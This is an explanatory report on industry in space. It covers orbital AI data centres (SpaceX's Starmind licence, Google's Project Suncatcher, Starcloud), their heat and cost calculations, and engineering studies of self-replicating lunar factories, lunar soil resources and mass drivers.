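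Robots could use solar power to make the methane from water and carbon dioxide, which would recycle the carbon and avoid the shortage of gas. But making methane takes at least as much energy as burning it releases, which here means an average of about 16,000 terawatts over the year, or 800 times what people use today. Burning it would add heat equal to about 14% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the launches continued at that rate, the planet would have to warm by about 8°C to radiate the added heat away. Spreading the launches over five years would divide the power and the rate of heating by five, but wouldn't change the total amount of methane.

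Chemical rockets fuelled with all the natural gas the world produces today could launch about 280 million tonnes a year. Reaching that rate would take between 16 and 17 doublings from the 2025 launch rate, while reaching a trillion tonnes a year would take 28. The lower rate is easily enough to send mines and factories to other worlds, but the material for the satellite rings would have to come from places with weaker gravity, where machines such as mass drivers (electromagnetic launch tracks) could throw it into space without propellant.

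## Computing in orbit: designs, tests and costs

Orbital data centers are the only space stage that companies are pursuing without waiting for superintelligence or robot factories. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the safe use of space, lists nine companies that plan to build them (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX has the largest plan, and on 25 November 2026 it obtained an American licence for up to a million satellites.

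The main attraction of computing in orbit is sunlight. Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, is in sunlight almost all the time. According to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's paper on Project Suncatcher, a panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on the ground. Engineers have long wanted to collect solar power in space, but getting the electricity down to Earth is hard. An orbiting data center uses the power on board, so only data has to travel to and from the ground.

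The satellites also need no land or grid connection. Lawsuits, land fights, local opposition and overloaded grids are delaying AI data centers on the ground, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026). Orbital, a five-month-old startup, had raised $5 million when it applied to launch 10 gigawatts of computing.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that ground data centers rely on grid power, active cooling, dense networks and human maintenance. A satellite needs power, cooling and networking equipment light enough to launch, and it has to operate mostly without human maintenance.

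### What the satellite carries

The solar array is the largest part. SpaceX's first design, AI1, was 70 metres across and 20 metres tall, with 150 kilowatts of panels to run an average of 120 kilowatts of computing, according to Quartz (2026). At the stated 250 watts per square metre, the panels would cover 600 square metres. SpaceX then enlarged the design to more than 250 kilowatts of panels, 20% more than the International Space Station has, according to Jin (2026).

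The chips are much the same as those on the ground, but they need shielding from radiation. Google's researchers assume shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, which weighs 27 kg per square metre. Packing the chips tightly saves weight because it leaves less surface to shield.

Satellites also need laser links to one another and to the ground, and the speed required depends on the work. One satellite can handle many requests to a trained model (inference) by itself, but training a large model can require thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes dividing the work between scattered satellites that serve nearby users and tight formations in dawn-dusk orbits that act as data centers.

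### Getting rid of the heat

Chips turn practically all their electricity into heat. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose it only by radiating it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε σ A T⁴

A is the area, T the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, and is about 0.9 for a good radiator.

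A radiator at 60°C (333 K) emits about 630 watts per square metre. Even edge-on to the Sun, it absorbs roughly 50 watts per square metre of infrared from the Earth, which leaves a net loss of about 575. Rejecting 100 kilowatts therefore takes 174 square metres of surface. A panel that radiates from both sides needs half that area, about a third of a tennis court.

The weights below assume that a radiator panel and its coolant weigh 5 kg per square metre.

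| Radiator temperature | Net heat lost per square metre of surface | Two-sided panel for 100 kW | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 325 W | 154 m² | 770 kg |
| 60°C | 575 W | 87 m² | 435 kg |
| 80°C | 740 W | 68 m² | 340 kg |

At 60°C, the radiator is much smaller than the 400 square metres of solar panels needed to supply 100 kilowatts, but its weight is a harder problem than its size. SpaceX wants a whole satellite to provide about 100 kilowatts per tonne, and the radiator alone would weigh almost half a tonne. A hotter radiator would weigh less, but the chips would have to be hotter still for heat to flow into it.

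Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* argues that heat will limit orbital data centers more than launch capacity will. Heat limits how light the satellites can be, but it doesn't rule them out. The space station's main cooling loops already remove about 70 kilowatts of heat, though with far heavier equipment.

Engineers could also save weight by moving the heat a shorter distance. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a long satellite made of panels that each combine solar cells, chips and a radiator. Neighbouring computers are half a metre apart and exchange 800 gigabits per second over copper, so they don't need lasers. Google's researchers also expect designs to become more integrated if companies build them in large numbers.

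### Google's Project Suncatcher

Google's design spreads the computer over many small satellites, because a single giant satellite would need assembly in orbit. The example in the Suncatcher paper has 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, at an altitude of about 650 km. Neighbouring satellites are 100 to 200 metres apart.

The satellites mostly stay in formation without thrust. Each follows a slightly different orbit, but all the orbits take the same time, so the satellites circle the centre of the group and return to their places. The Earth's bulge at the equator disturbs this pattern. In a simplified simulation, a small change to the formation's shape reduced the velocity correction needed to less than 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre from the centre. Thrusters can easily supply that, though nobody has flown such a large group this close together.

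Flying satellites close together makes the laser links between them much faster. Commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, while Google wants about 10,000. Ground data centers already use transceivers that could reach this speed, but they need hundreds of times as much light as a long-distance satellite link receives. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so beyond a certain range, halving the distance quadruples the light received. Google's team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short path in a laboratory, but has not yet shown that two moving satellites can do the same.

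They also tested a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, in a proton beam. Behind the assumed shielding, a chip in this orbit would receive about 750 rads (a measure of absorbed radiation) in five years. The TPU's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, but one chip kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested. Permanent radiation damage therefore looks like a minor problem over five years.

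Temporary errors are a bigger problem. About once per 17 rads, a particle changed a result without setting off any alarm. In orbit, that means about nine silent errors per chip per year. The researchers consider this probably acceptable for inference, where it might spoil one answer in three million. But a training run on 10,000 chips would have a silent error every six minutes, and they say the effect on training needs further study. The beam delivered five years of radiation in hours or less, so the test couldn't show what five years of vacuum and temperature changes would do.

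The paper's best-known figure is $200 a kilogram, the launch price at which orbit might compete with ground power. The calculation uses a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kg, has panels of about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years:

575 kg × $200 ÷ (28 kW × 5 years) ≈ $820 per kilowatt per year

At $200 a kilogram, the paper estimates that launch would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year, similar to the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers pay for a kilowatt of power for a year. At Falcon 9's price of $3,600 a kilogram, launch would cost $14,700. But the orbital figure covers only launch and leaves out making the satellite, while the price of electricity on the ground includes building the power station. Launch at $200 a kilogram would no longer rule out orbital computing, but the total cost could still be higher than on the ground.

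### Chips that have already flown

In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an NVIDIA H100, a common data center chip. The company used the chip to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and to run Google's Gemma model.

Starcloud's test showed that a commercial AI chip can survive launch and do ordinary work in orbit. But the chip, an H100, uses at most about 700 watts, and a little over a square metre of radiating surface at 60°C can shed that much heat. SpaceX's planned satellites would have to shed about 250 times as much. The test also didn't include a network of chips or a large radiator, both of which an orbital data center would need.

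Investors have funded larger attempts. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*), and Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites.

### SpaceX's Starmind

In its application, SpaceX described its system, Starmind, as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). A Kardashev II civilization uses all the energy of its star, as a complete Dyson swarm would allow. The million satellites would run on about one part in two quadrillion of the Sun's output.

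The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, allows the satellites to fly in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km, though SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000 km. The FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for preventing debris only below 600 km, so the company must submit a final debris plan before using the four bands above that. SpaceX also wants to leave some dead satellites in distant orbits around the Earth or the Sun, but the FCC had too little information to decide whether to allow this and postponed the decision.

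SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Riley reports that missing any of these deadlines would void the licence. But SpaceX doesn't have to post a bond, so it would lose no deposit if it gave up.

Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the licence. Amazon called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan", and the astronomers fear it would harm the night sky. The FCC held that damage to astronomy or the environment was outside its jurisdiction. It also declined to judge whether the business would work, so the licence is not evidence that it will.

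On 1 December 2026, the chip company NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for these satellites that it is designing with SpaceX. It holds 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in a third of the usual space, and the companies plan to launch it in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. NVIDIA expects it to do inference for users on the ground and analyse images from other satellites, but doesn't mention training large models.

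### Where the 175 gigawatts comes from

News reports often give Starmind's capacity as 175 gigawatts. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) gets this figure by multiplying a million satellites by an average of 175 kilowatts each. The total is the news website's own calculation, not a licence condition. It would be about three times the average power that all the world's data centers used in 2025.

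The figure for each satellite is plausible. NVIDIA plans for about 2.5 kilowatts per AI chip in ground data centers, including supporting equipment, so 72 chips would need 180 kilowatts. But SpaceX has already changed the design once, and a million of the original AI1 satellites would provide 120 gigawatts.

In its application, SpaceX instead assumed 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellites, according to the trade website Space Connect. The company's goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year is based on that ratio. The application named no processors, as Converge Digest noted, so the 100 kilowatts was a target for a machine SpaceX had not yet specified. The AI1 design that SpaceX presented in June 2026 had about 70 kilowatts per ton, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*.

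These two figures give a range for the weight of the constellation. The table assumes 175 kilowatts per satellite and a five-year life, the lifetime that the data center contractor Introl gives for SpaceX's plan.

| | At 100 kW per tonne | At 70 kW per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite | 1.75 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes |
| A million satellites | 1.75 million tonnes | 2.5 million tonnes |
| Replacements each year | 350,000 tonnes | 500,000 tonnes |
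| Full 100-tonne Starship flights a year | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Compared with the world's payload in 2025 | 122 times | 174 times |

SpaceX would thus need 10 to 14 flights a day just to keep the constellation at full size. American authorities have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, according to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*. With full loads, 145 flights a year could maintain 29,000 to 41,000 satellites, or 5 to 7 gigawatts. Canales concludes that SpaceX will get no further than a pilot fleet. (Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence.)

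That is a fair reading of what SpaceX can do today, but the deadlines are years away. If the world's payload doubled every 17 months from its 2025 level, as SpaceX's did between 2019 and 2025, rockets would lift about 940,000 tonnes in total by the November 2035 deadline. The first 100,000 satellites would be at most a quarter of that. SpaceX therefore wouldn't have to grow faster than it has before to meet the licence's terms, but that growth would have to resume after this year's fall and last for a decade.

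In its answer to the objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX relies on much faster growth, with Starship lifting millions of tons a year. In its application, SpaceX imagined one flight an hour carrying 200 tonnes, or 1.75 million tonnes a year. It also claimed in the application that launches from Earth could eventually add a terawatt of computing a year, which would take nearly six such flights an hour.

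### Whether orbit is cheaper

SpaceX told the FCC that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within a few years, as Scientific American reported. However, its draft share prospectus warned that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have to list such risks by law, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expects orbital computing to fail. But SpaceX also sells launches, which gives it a commercial interest in the optimistic claim.

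Independent estimates are less favourable. Canales reviewed four cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost from about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground.

Launch price explains part of the disagreement. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* calculates that launching a cluster of 1,000 AI chips on a Falcon 9 would cost $74,000 per chip, more than the chip itself costs. At SpaceX's target of $100 a kilogram for Starship, it would cost $1,600 per chip. These figures assume only 16 kg per chip and leave out equipment such as solar panels and radiators. A Starmind satellite with 72 chips would weigh 24 to 35 kg per chip, which raises the Starship figure to between $2,400 and $3,500.

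The cost of launch still leaves out most of what a data center costs. A fuller formula for the yearly cost of a kilowatt of computing in orbit is

yearly cost = (C + m × (h + p)) / L

C is the price of the chips and servers per kilowatt, m the satellite's weight per kilowatt, h the cost of building the satellite per kilogram, p the launch price per kilogram, and L the lifetime in years.

Suppose the chips and servers cost $30,000 per kilowatt and last five years, whether in orbit or on the ground. The satellite weighs 14 kg per kilowatt and costs $500 a kilogram to build and $200 a kilogram to launch. On the ground, each kilowatt needs $1,000 of electricity a year, and the building and its cooling cost $12,000 per kilowatt over 15 years. These are round numbers, and the $500 is a guess at what mass production could achieve. The totals leave out interest and staff.

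| Change from the central case | Orbit, per kW per year | Ground, per kW per year | Orbit compared with ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,960 | $7,800 | 1.02 |
| Launch costs $1,000 a kilogram | $10,200 | $7,800 | 1.31 |
| Launch and construction each cost $1,000 a kilogram | $11,600 | $7,800 | 1.49 |
| Satellite weighs 10 kg per kilowatt | $7,400 | $7,800 | 0.95 |
| Satellite weighs 20 kg per kilowatt | $8,800 | $7,800 | 1.13 |
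| Satellite and its chips last four years | $9,950 | $7,800 | 1.28 |
| 5% of chips in orbit fail each year | $9,020 | $7,800 | 1.16 |
| Ground electricity costs $3,000 a year | $7,960 | $9,800 | 0.81 |

Chips make up about three-quarters of the cost both in orbit and on the ground, so free sunlight can save only the $1,000 for electricity, or 13% of the ground cost. Losing one year of the chips' life cancels that saving. On the ground, a technician can replace a failed chip in minutes, and the owner can keep the building and power supply when newer chips arrive. In orbit, the simplest way to handle failures is to launch spare chips, as the Suncatcher paper suggests, and the panels and radiators burn up with the old chips at the end of the satellite's life.

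Raising launch and construction costs to $1,000 a kilogram each is enough to reach the bottom of the range Canales reports. The companies' own assumptions about launch costs vary widely. Starcloud has used $30 a kilogram, while its chief executive cited $500 in March.

The best argument for orbit may be speed. Suppose a kilowatt of chips earns $12,000 a year, of which $4,200 would be profit on the ground. A company that waits two years for a grid connection then gives up $8,400 in profit. Spread over the chips' five-year life, that is about $1,700 a year, enough to justify paying a fifth more to run them in orbit. But orbit saves time only if the satellites are ready before the grid connection. Musk expects the first one to reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest, and a ground project could be connected before SpaceX is launching satellites in bulk.

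### Whether this changes the order of the scenarios

In *AI 2027*, robot factories fill the Earth before industry moves into space. If SpaceX keeps to its plans, large-scale launching could start while there are few or no robot factories, which would give a later robot economy a head start. A launch rate of 350,000 to 500,000 tonnes a year would be about seven doublings above the 2025 rate, a quarter of the 28 needed to reach a trillion tonnes a year. This would save seven years if the robot economy's launch rate doubled every year, but only 14 months if it doubled every two months.

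Manufacturing would stay on Earth, though, where factories make every chip, solar panel and radiator that goes into these satellites. A constellation of a million satellites, each with 72 AI chips, would need about 14 million new AI chips a year for replacements alone. More satellites therefore require more factories on the ground, so the scenarios' order still holds for manufacturing.

A robot economy might have less use for orbital data centers than today's companies do, since special economic zones would ease the shortages that make orbit attractive. Launching satellites is also a slow way to gain energy. Starship burns methane containing about 140 kilowatt-hours of energy for each kilogram it carries, so lifting one kilowatt of Starmind takes 1,400 to 2,000 kilowatt-hours. The satellite needs two to three months in sunlight to generate that much, not counting the energy used to build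 it. Binder's design for solar power on the ground generates all the energy used to make it in about ten days, and its electricity can run the factories that make more panels.

SpaceX is interested in orbit because of present-day shortages and the hope of cheap launches, neither of which depends on superintelligence. It already talks of making satellites on the Moon from material found there, so that not everything would have to be launched from Earth.

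## Engineering studies of industry on the Moon and asteroids

A lunar factory's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make from local material. The rest would have to come from Earth. Engineers sometimes call these "vitamin parts" because they weigh little but the factory can't grow without them.

Suppose a 100-tonne factory doubles its mass every year. After ten doublings it weighs 102,400 tonnes. A factory with starting mass M₀ and closure C needs a total of

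(1 − C) × M₀ × (2ⁿ − 1)

in imports to complete n doublings.

| Closure | Imports over ten doublings (tonnes) | Imports for the tenth doubling alone (tonnes) | Mass in low Earth orbit needed for the tenth (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| 99% | 1,023 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 99.9% | 102 | 51 | 205 |

The last column assumes that landing one tonne near the Moon's poles takes about four tonnes in low Earth orbit, a ratio from *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), which first appeared in 2013. At 90% closure, the tenth year's cargo alone would take seven times the payload that the world's rockets carried in 2025, while at 99.9% closure two full Starships could lift that year's cargo.

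Imports have to double as often as the factory does. If rockets can deliver only a fixed tonnage each year, a factory with 99% closure can add at most a hundred times that tonnage each year, so its growth becomes linear. Raising closure from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, postpones this limit by a little more than three doublings. An industry that grew to a trillion tonnes with 99.9% closure would still need a billion tonnes from Earth. Delivering that much would require launching four billion tonnes to low Earth orbit, which would take about 14 years if rockets burned all the natural gas the world produces.

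### The 1980 lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought a team to the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. The proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), contain the design that most later work starts from. In that design, a 100-tonne seed factory lands on the Moon, unpacks itself into a disc 120 metres across, and makes 100 tonnes of its own components per working year.

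| Part of the seed | What it does | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | Let robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plants | Separate minerals and extract elements with acid | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | Casts parts and cuts them with lasers | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | Puts machines together and mends them | 6–7 |
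| Computers | Run the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Covers the site and supplies power | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The nominal seed uses 1.7 megawatts, but the estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because nobody knew how much power the chemical plants would need.

The team assumed the one-year replication time and the 100-tonne figure, then checked whether machines of about that size could plausibly do the work. They called their numbers "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle.

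The chapter has the factory's output reaching about a million tonnes a year in "just 10 years", but those are working years. The accompanying table allows two calendar years for each one, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the lunar night, so reaching a million tonnes takes 20 calendar years. That figure also assumes that all the machines work together on each new copy and that every part starts contributing as soon as it is finished. Growth then compounds continuously, by a factor of about 2.7 per working year instead of 2. If each factory builds its own copy alone, output after 20 calendar years is only 51,200 tonnes a year.

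The team based its closure estimate on earlier studies of space factories that make products rather than copies of themselves. Those studies had found 90–96% closure attainable. The imports would include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, gives the 1980 design a closure of 80%, which would double the imports in the first row of the table above. The team admitted that the smallest machine economy able to sustain itself "remains unknown".

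The study proposed testing self-replication on Earth in four phases. Robots would first assemble copies of themselves from ready-made parts. By the third phase they would work from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth they would get only soil and ore. The abstract of a journal article on the study, *Advanced automation for space missions*, describes missions becoming feasible "by the century's end". More than 25 years after that date, nobody has built a factory that could pass the fourth phase.

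### A smaller seed

Philip Metzger and his co-authors, then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, looked for a way to land much less equipment on the Moon. The first equipment in their plan can't copy itself, but it can build crude machines from poor alloys. Those machines build somewhat better ones, and the process repeats until the lunar industry has advanced from roughly the technology of the 1700s to that of the 2000s.

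The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and uses 64 kilowatts. It consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together the printers can make 4 kg of parts an hour.

| Generation | New products | Electronics | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | All from Earth | People, by remote control or on site |
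| 2.0 and 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Mostly from Earth; simple components made locally by 2.5 | People, by remote control |
| 3.0 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local, chips imported | People, with trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | 95% local | Robots under close supervision |
| 5.0 | Chips, robots, spacecraft | 99% local | Robots under loose supervision |
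| 6.0 | Everything it needs | 100% local | Robots, almost alone |

In the fast version of the model, 41 tonnes landed on the Moon become 40,000 tonnes of equipment with as many as 100,000 robots. In the slow version, which runs the printers at half their rate, 12 tonnes become 156 tonnes with 60 robots. Going from the first generation to the last takes six two-year steps, or 12 years, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of about 20.

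An industry that grows from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes in 12 years doubles every year, which is also the usual estimate for a robot economy on Earth. Metzger and colleagues then assume that the industry moves to the asteroid belt and triples its energy use every year. If its mass also tripled every year, it would reach a trillion tonnes about 28 years after the first landing. The race ending of *AI 2027* allows four to four and a half years after the robots leave Earth.

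The model is very sensitive to printing speed. It assumes 0.5 kg an hour, when commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, each generation might need ten years to build the next. Even a factory of printers alone would grow slowly. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own weight. (The paper gives three months, which would require twice the speed.) The paper suggests casting most parts in printed moulds, which it estimates would easily bring the rate to 1 kg an hour.

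Sunlight matters almost as much. Equipment could run 70% of the time only on a few high ridges near the poles, where the Sun rarely sets. Nearer the equator, it could run about 40% of the time, and the industry would end up less than a tenth the size.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) models such setbacks together for a set of equipment that has the same power demand. Under the published assumptions, the set makes 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. With printers running at 0.1 kg an hour, 40% sunlight and a fifth of the parts failing inspection, it makes 2.24 tonnes. At that rate, a 7.7-tonne set would take more than three years to make its own weight in parts. A successor made of crude alloys, which is assumed in the model to be two and a half times as heavy, would take more than eight years.

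Metzger became more cautious in his 2016 paper, which allows two to four decades for building a self-sufficient industry and recommends doing it beside a crewed base. Without one, he writes, the earlier model "may prove far too simplistic as hardware fails" and nobody is there to repair it. Using the International Space Station's cost per tonne, he estimates that the equipment would cost $17–60 billion. He considers this an overestimate because factory machines don't have to keep people alive. The base would cost more than the equipment.

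Newer designs differ widely in how much power they assume. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) assumes 2 megawatts for a 20-tonne factory module, or 100 kilowatts per tonne. The 1980 seed has 17 kilowatts per tonne, and Metzger's first set has about 8. This twelvefold range affects how much of the factory has to be power supply, and so how fast the factory can double.

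Other recent work has an easier goal than replication. *Mars Seed* (2026) describes a 20-tonne plant that would use microbes to turn Martian air, ice and soil into 870 square metres of living space over about two of the 26-month intervals between launch opportunities to Mars. The plant cannot build copies of itself, so a second one would also have to come from Earth. Even for this easier goal, many scientific questions remain open, and the answers could change the plant's mass and power needs.

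### What the soil contains

Lunar soil has plenty of the elements that make up most of a machine. Soil from the maria, the dark plains visible from Earth, is 41% oxygen, 20% silicon, 13% iron, 7% aluminium, 6% magnesium and 3% titanium, according to Freitas and Gilbreath's table. A tonne of it contains only about 104 grams of carbon, 95 grams of nitrogen, 55 grams of hydrogen and 14 grams of copper. A factory would have to process about 10,000 tonnes of soil to get one tonne of carbon.

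The 1980 team measured this problem with what they called an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil needed for each kilogram of machine. For element n it is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the machine, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that the chemical plant recovers (they assumed 93%). A machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram. If aluminium can replace the copper, 160 grams of soil are enough. The lunar factory accordingly uses aluminium wire, insulated with spun basalt.

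A factory as varied as American industry, using 84 elements, would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product to make everything locally. The team's own design used 18 elements and needed 45 kg. In both cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil would supply 90% of the product's mass. The remaining 10% requires most of the soil because it consists of rare elements, so the team thought importing 5–10% might be cheaper.

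(These percentages cover chemical elements only. A factory can have all the right elements and still be unable to make a ball bearing.)

Ice at the lunar poles could supply carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen. Metzger and colleagues call its discovery "game-changing" because it would allow plastics, rubber and rocket fuel to be made from lunar material. But they also describe the ice as a limited resource and want to move industry to the asteroids, which have water, carbon, silicates and metals, as quickly as possible. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* also concludes that a lunar factory would need asteroid material to supply what it still lacked. However, signals take too long to reach the asteroid belt for people on Earth to steer robots there, whereas the delay for a robot on the Moon is under three seconds.

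Chips are the hardest product to make off Earth. Silicon is available, but chip factories also need extremely pure materials, dust-free rooms and very heavy equipment. One of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with ultraviolet light, weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole 1980 seed. In the Metzger model, the third generation includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment solely for building clean laboratories, and the first lunar chips are cruder than those made on Earth.

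Chips are so light that importing them works well at first, but the imports grow with the factory. If chips made up a thousandth of its mass, ten doublings of the 100-tonne seed would take about 100 tonnes of chips, and twenty would take about 105,000 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues also found that without local chip-making, launches from Earth grow exponentially and become unaffordable within a few decades.

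### Throwing material off the Moon

A mass driver is essentially an electric motor unrolled into a straight track. Coils along the track switch on and off in sequence, magnetically pulling forward a carrier that holds the load. At the end, the carrier releases its load, brakes and returns for another. The Moon has no air, so a load can leave at full speed at ground level without burning up.

Launching a kilogram at the Moon's escape velocity of 2.38 km per second takes ½v² of energy, which is 2.8 megajoules, or 0.79 kilowatt-hours, before losses. For comparison, *Assessment of the 5 August 2026 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that a discarded upper stage of about four tonnes hit the Moon at 2.43 km per second. The stage carried as much energy as 2.8 tonnes of TNT, slightly more than a mass driver must give each four-tonne load.

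A satellite that produces 100 watts per kilogram could generate the energy for its own launch in about eight hours of sunlight if launched by mass driver, or about two months if launched by Starship. Launching a trillion tonnes from the Moon in a year would take 90 terawatts, more than four times the power people use now. Launching the same mass from Earth would take at least 2,000 terawatts.

The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the load can survive. For a final speed v and acceleration a, the length is v² / 2a.

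| Acceleration, in multiples of Earth's gravity | Track length | Time on the track |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 km | 24 seconds |
| 100 | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds |
| 1,800 | 160 m | 0.13 seconds |

Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist who popularised the idea in the 1970s, wanted to launch bags of soil, which can withstand almost any acceleration. He and his colleagues built laboratory models of the launcher, the last of which reached an acceleration of about 1,800 times Earth's gravity over a short distance. The soil would supply factories in orbit. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes an early design that would turn it into about 100,000 tons of components a year, enough for one 10-gigawatt solar power station. O'Neill imagined colonies of 10,000 people doing the manufacturing. Metzger recalls that the senator in charge of NASA's budget promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy".

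Finished satellites are more delicate than soil, so they need a longer track. Accelerating a two-tonne satellite at ten times Earth's gravity would take nearly half a gigawatt in the last moments before release. A velocity error of one centimetre per second at release puts a load more than two kilometres off course after three days, so loads need either small thrusters or something to catch them. *Space-Clock Elevator* (2026) suggests aiming them at rotating tethers, which would pass them on to higher orbits.

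### SpaceX's lunar factories

SpaceX has adopted much of this plan. In August 2026, Elon Musk told investors that the company would land "a lot of tonnage" on the Moon and build factories there with the help of robots (Gerut 2026, *‘Pure insanity’*). According to its filings, SpaceX intends to mine lunar soil for aluminium, titanium and silicon and build AI satellites mostly from these materials. It plans to ship the chips from Earth and launch the finished satellites with a mass driver. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* identifies the satellites as Starmind satellites.

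Musk said in February 2026 that adding more than a terawatt of computing a year would require lunar factories, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes his target as 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year. The lower figure is 25 times the power people use today.

At SpaceX's ratio of 100 kilowatts per tonne, 500 terawatts would weigh five billion tonnes. One or more mass drivers would have to launch about 90 satellites a second. Musk hopes that Starship will eventually carry ten million tons a year to orbit. If all of that were used for lunar deliveries, about 2.5 million tons would reach the Moon's surface, so imports could make up no more than 0.05% of the satellites' mass. A 1.75-tonne satellite with 72 AI chips could then contain less than a kilogram of parts from Earth, or 12 grams per chip. That may be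 enough for the bare silicon, but hardly for the memory, boards and connectors as well. SpaceX could therefore start with imported chips, as its filings describe, but it couldn't reach Musk's target while relying on them.

The company hasn't published a design for the factories or the mass driver. Quartz reported that Musk has said a "self-growing city on the Moon" could exist in less than ten years. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer whom Gerut interviewed, says Musk is "usually off by a few years". Jaret Matthews, who also left SpaceX and now builds lunar rovers, describes jagged, electrically charged dust that tends to cling to solar panels, and temperature differences of hundreds of degrees across a single machine. Two weeks of darkness follow every two weeks of light, so another of Gerut's sources expects the factories to need nuclear power.

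SpaceX is competing for $10 billion in NASA contracts to build a lunar base, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The contracts would pay for landers, power and roads, which a factory also needs, so they could help SpaceX with the early steps toward a factory even if NASA never orders one.

### What people have done so far

MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, extracted 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air in 16 runs between 2021 and 2023, the most anyone has made on another planet. The gas plant in Metzger's first set is meant to produce nearly 15 times that amount in an hour. MOXIE worked well, and engineers could build a bigger one, but it makes oxygen by splitting carbon dioxide, which the Moon has no atmosphere to supply.

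Tests of lunar soil processing have taken place on Earth. In the 1990s, NASA researchers released oxygen from Apollo samples by heating them with hydrogen. Metzger's team and its partners ran small oxygen plants on Mauna Kea, a Hawaiian volcano with suitable soil, in 2008 and 2010. In 2023, NASA extracted oxygen from simulated lunar soil in a vacuum chamber, and Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells from simulated soil. These experiments make the chemistry credible, but none shows that a plant can run for a year in lunar dust. By the end of 2025, nobody had made oxygen or metal on the Moon.

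Engineers have even less experience with asteroid mining. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned 5.4 grams of asteroid material to Earth in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned about 122 grams in 2023, seven years after launch. Both missions collected samples for scientific study and did not process any material in space.

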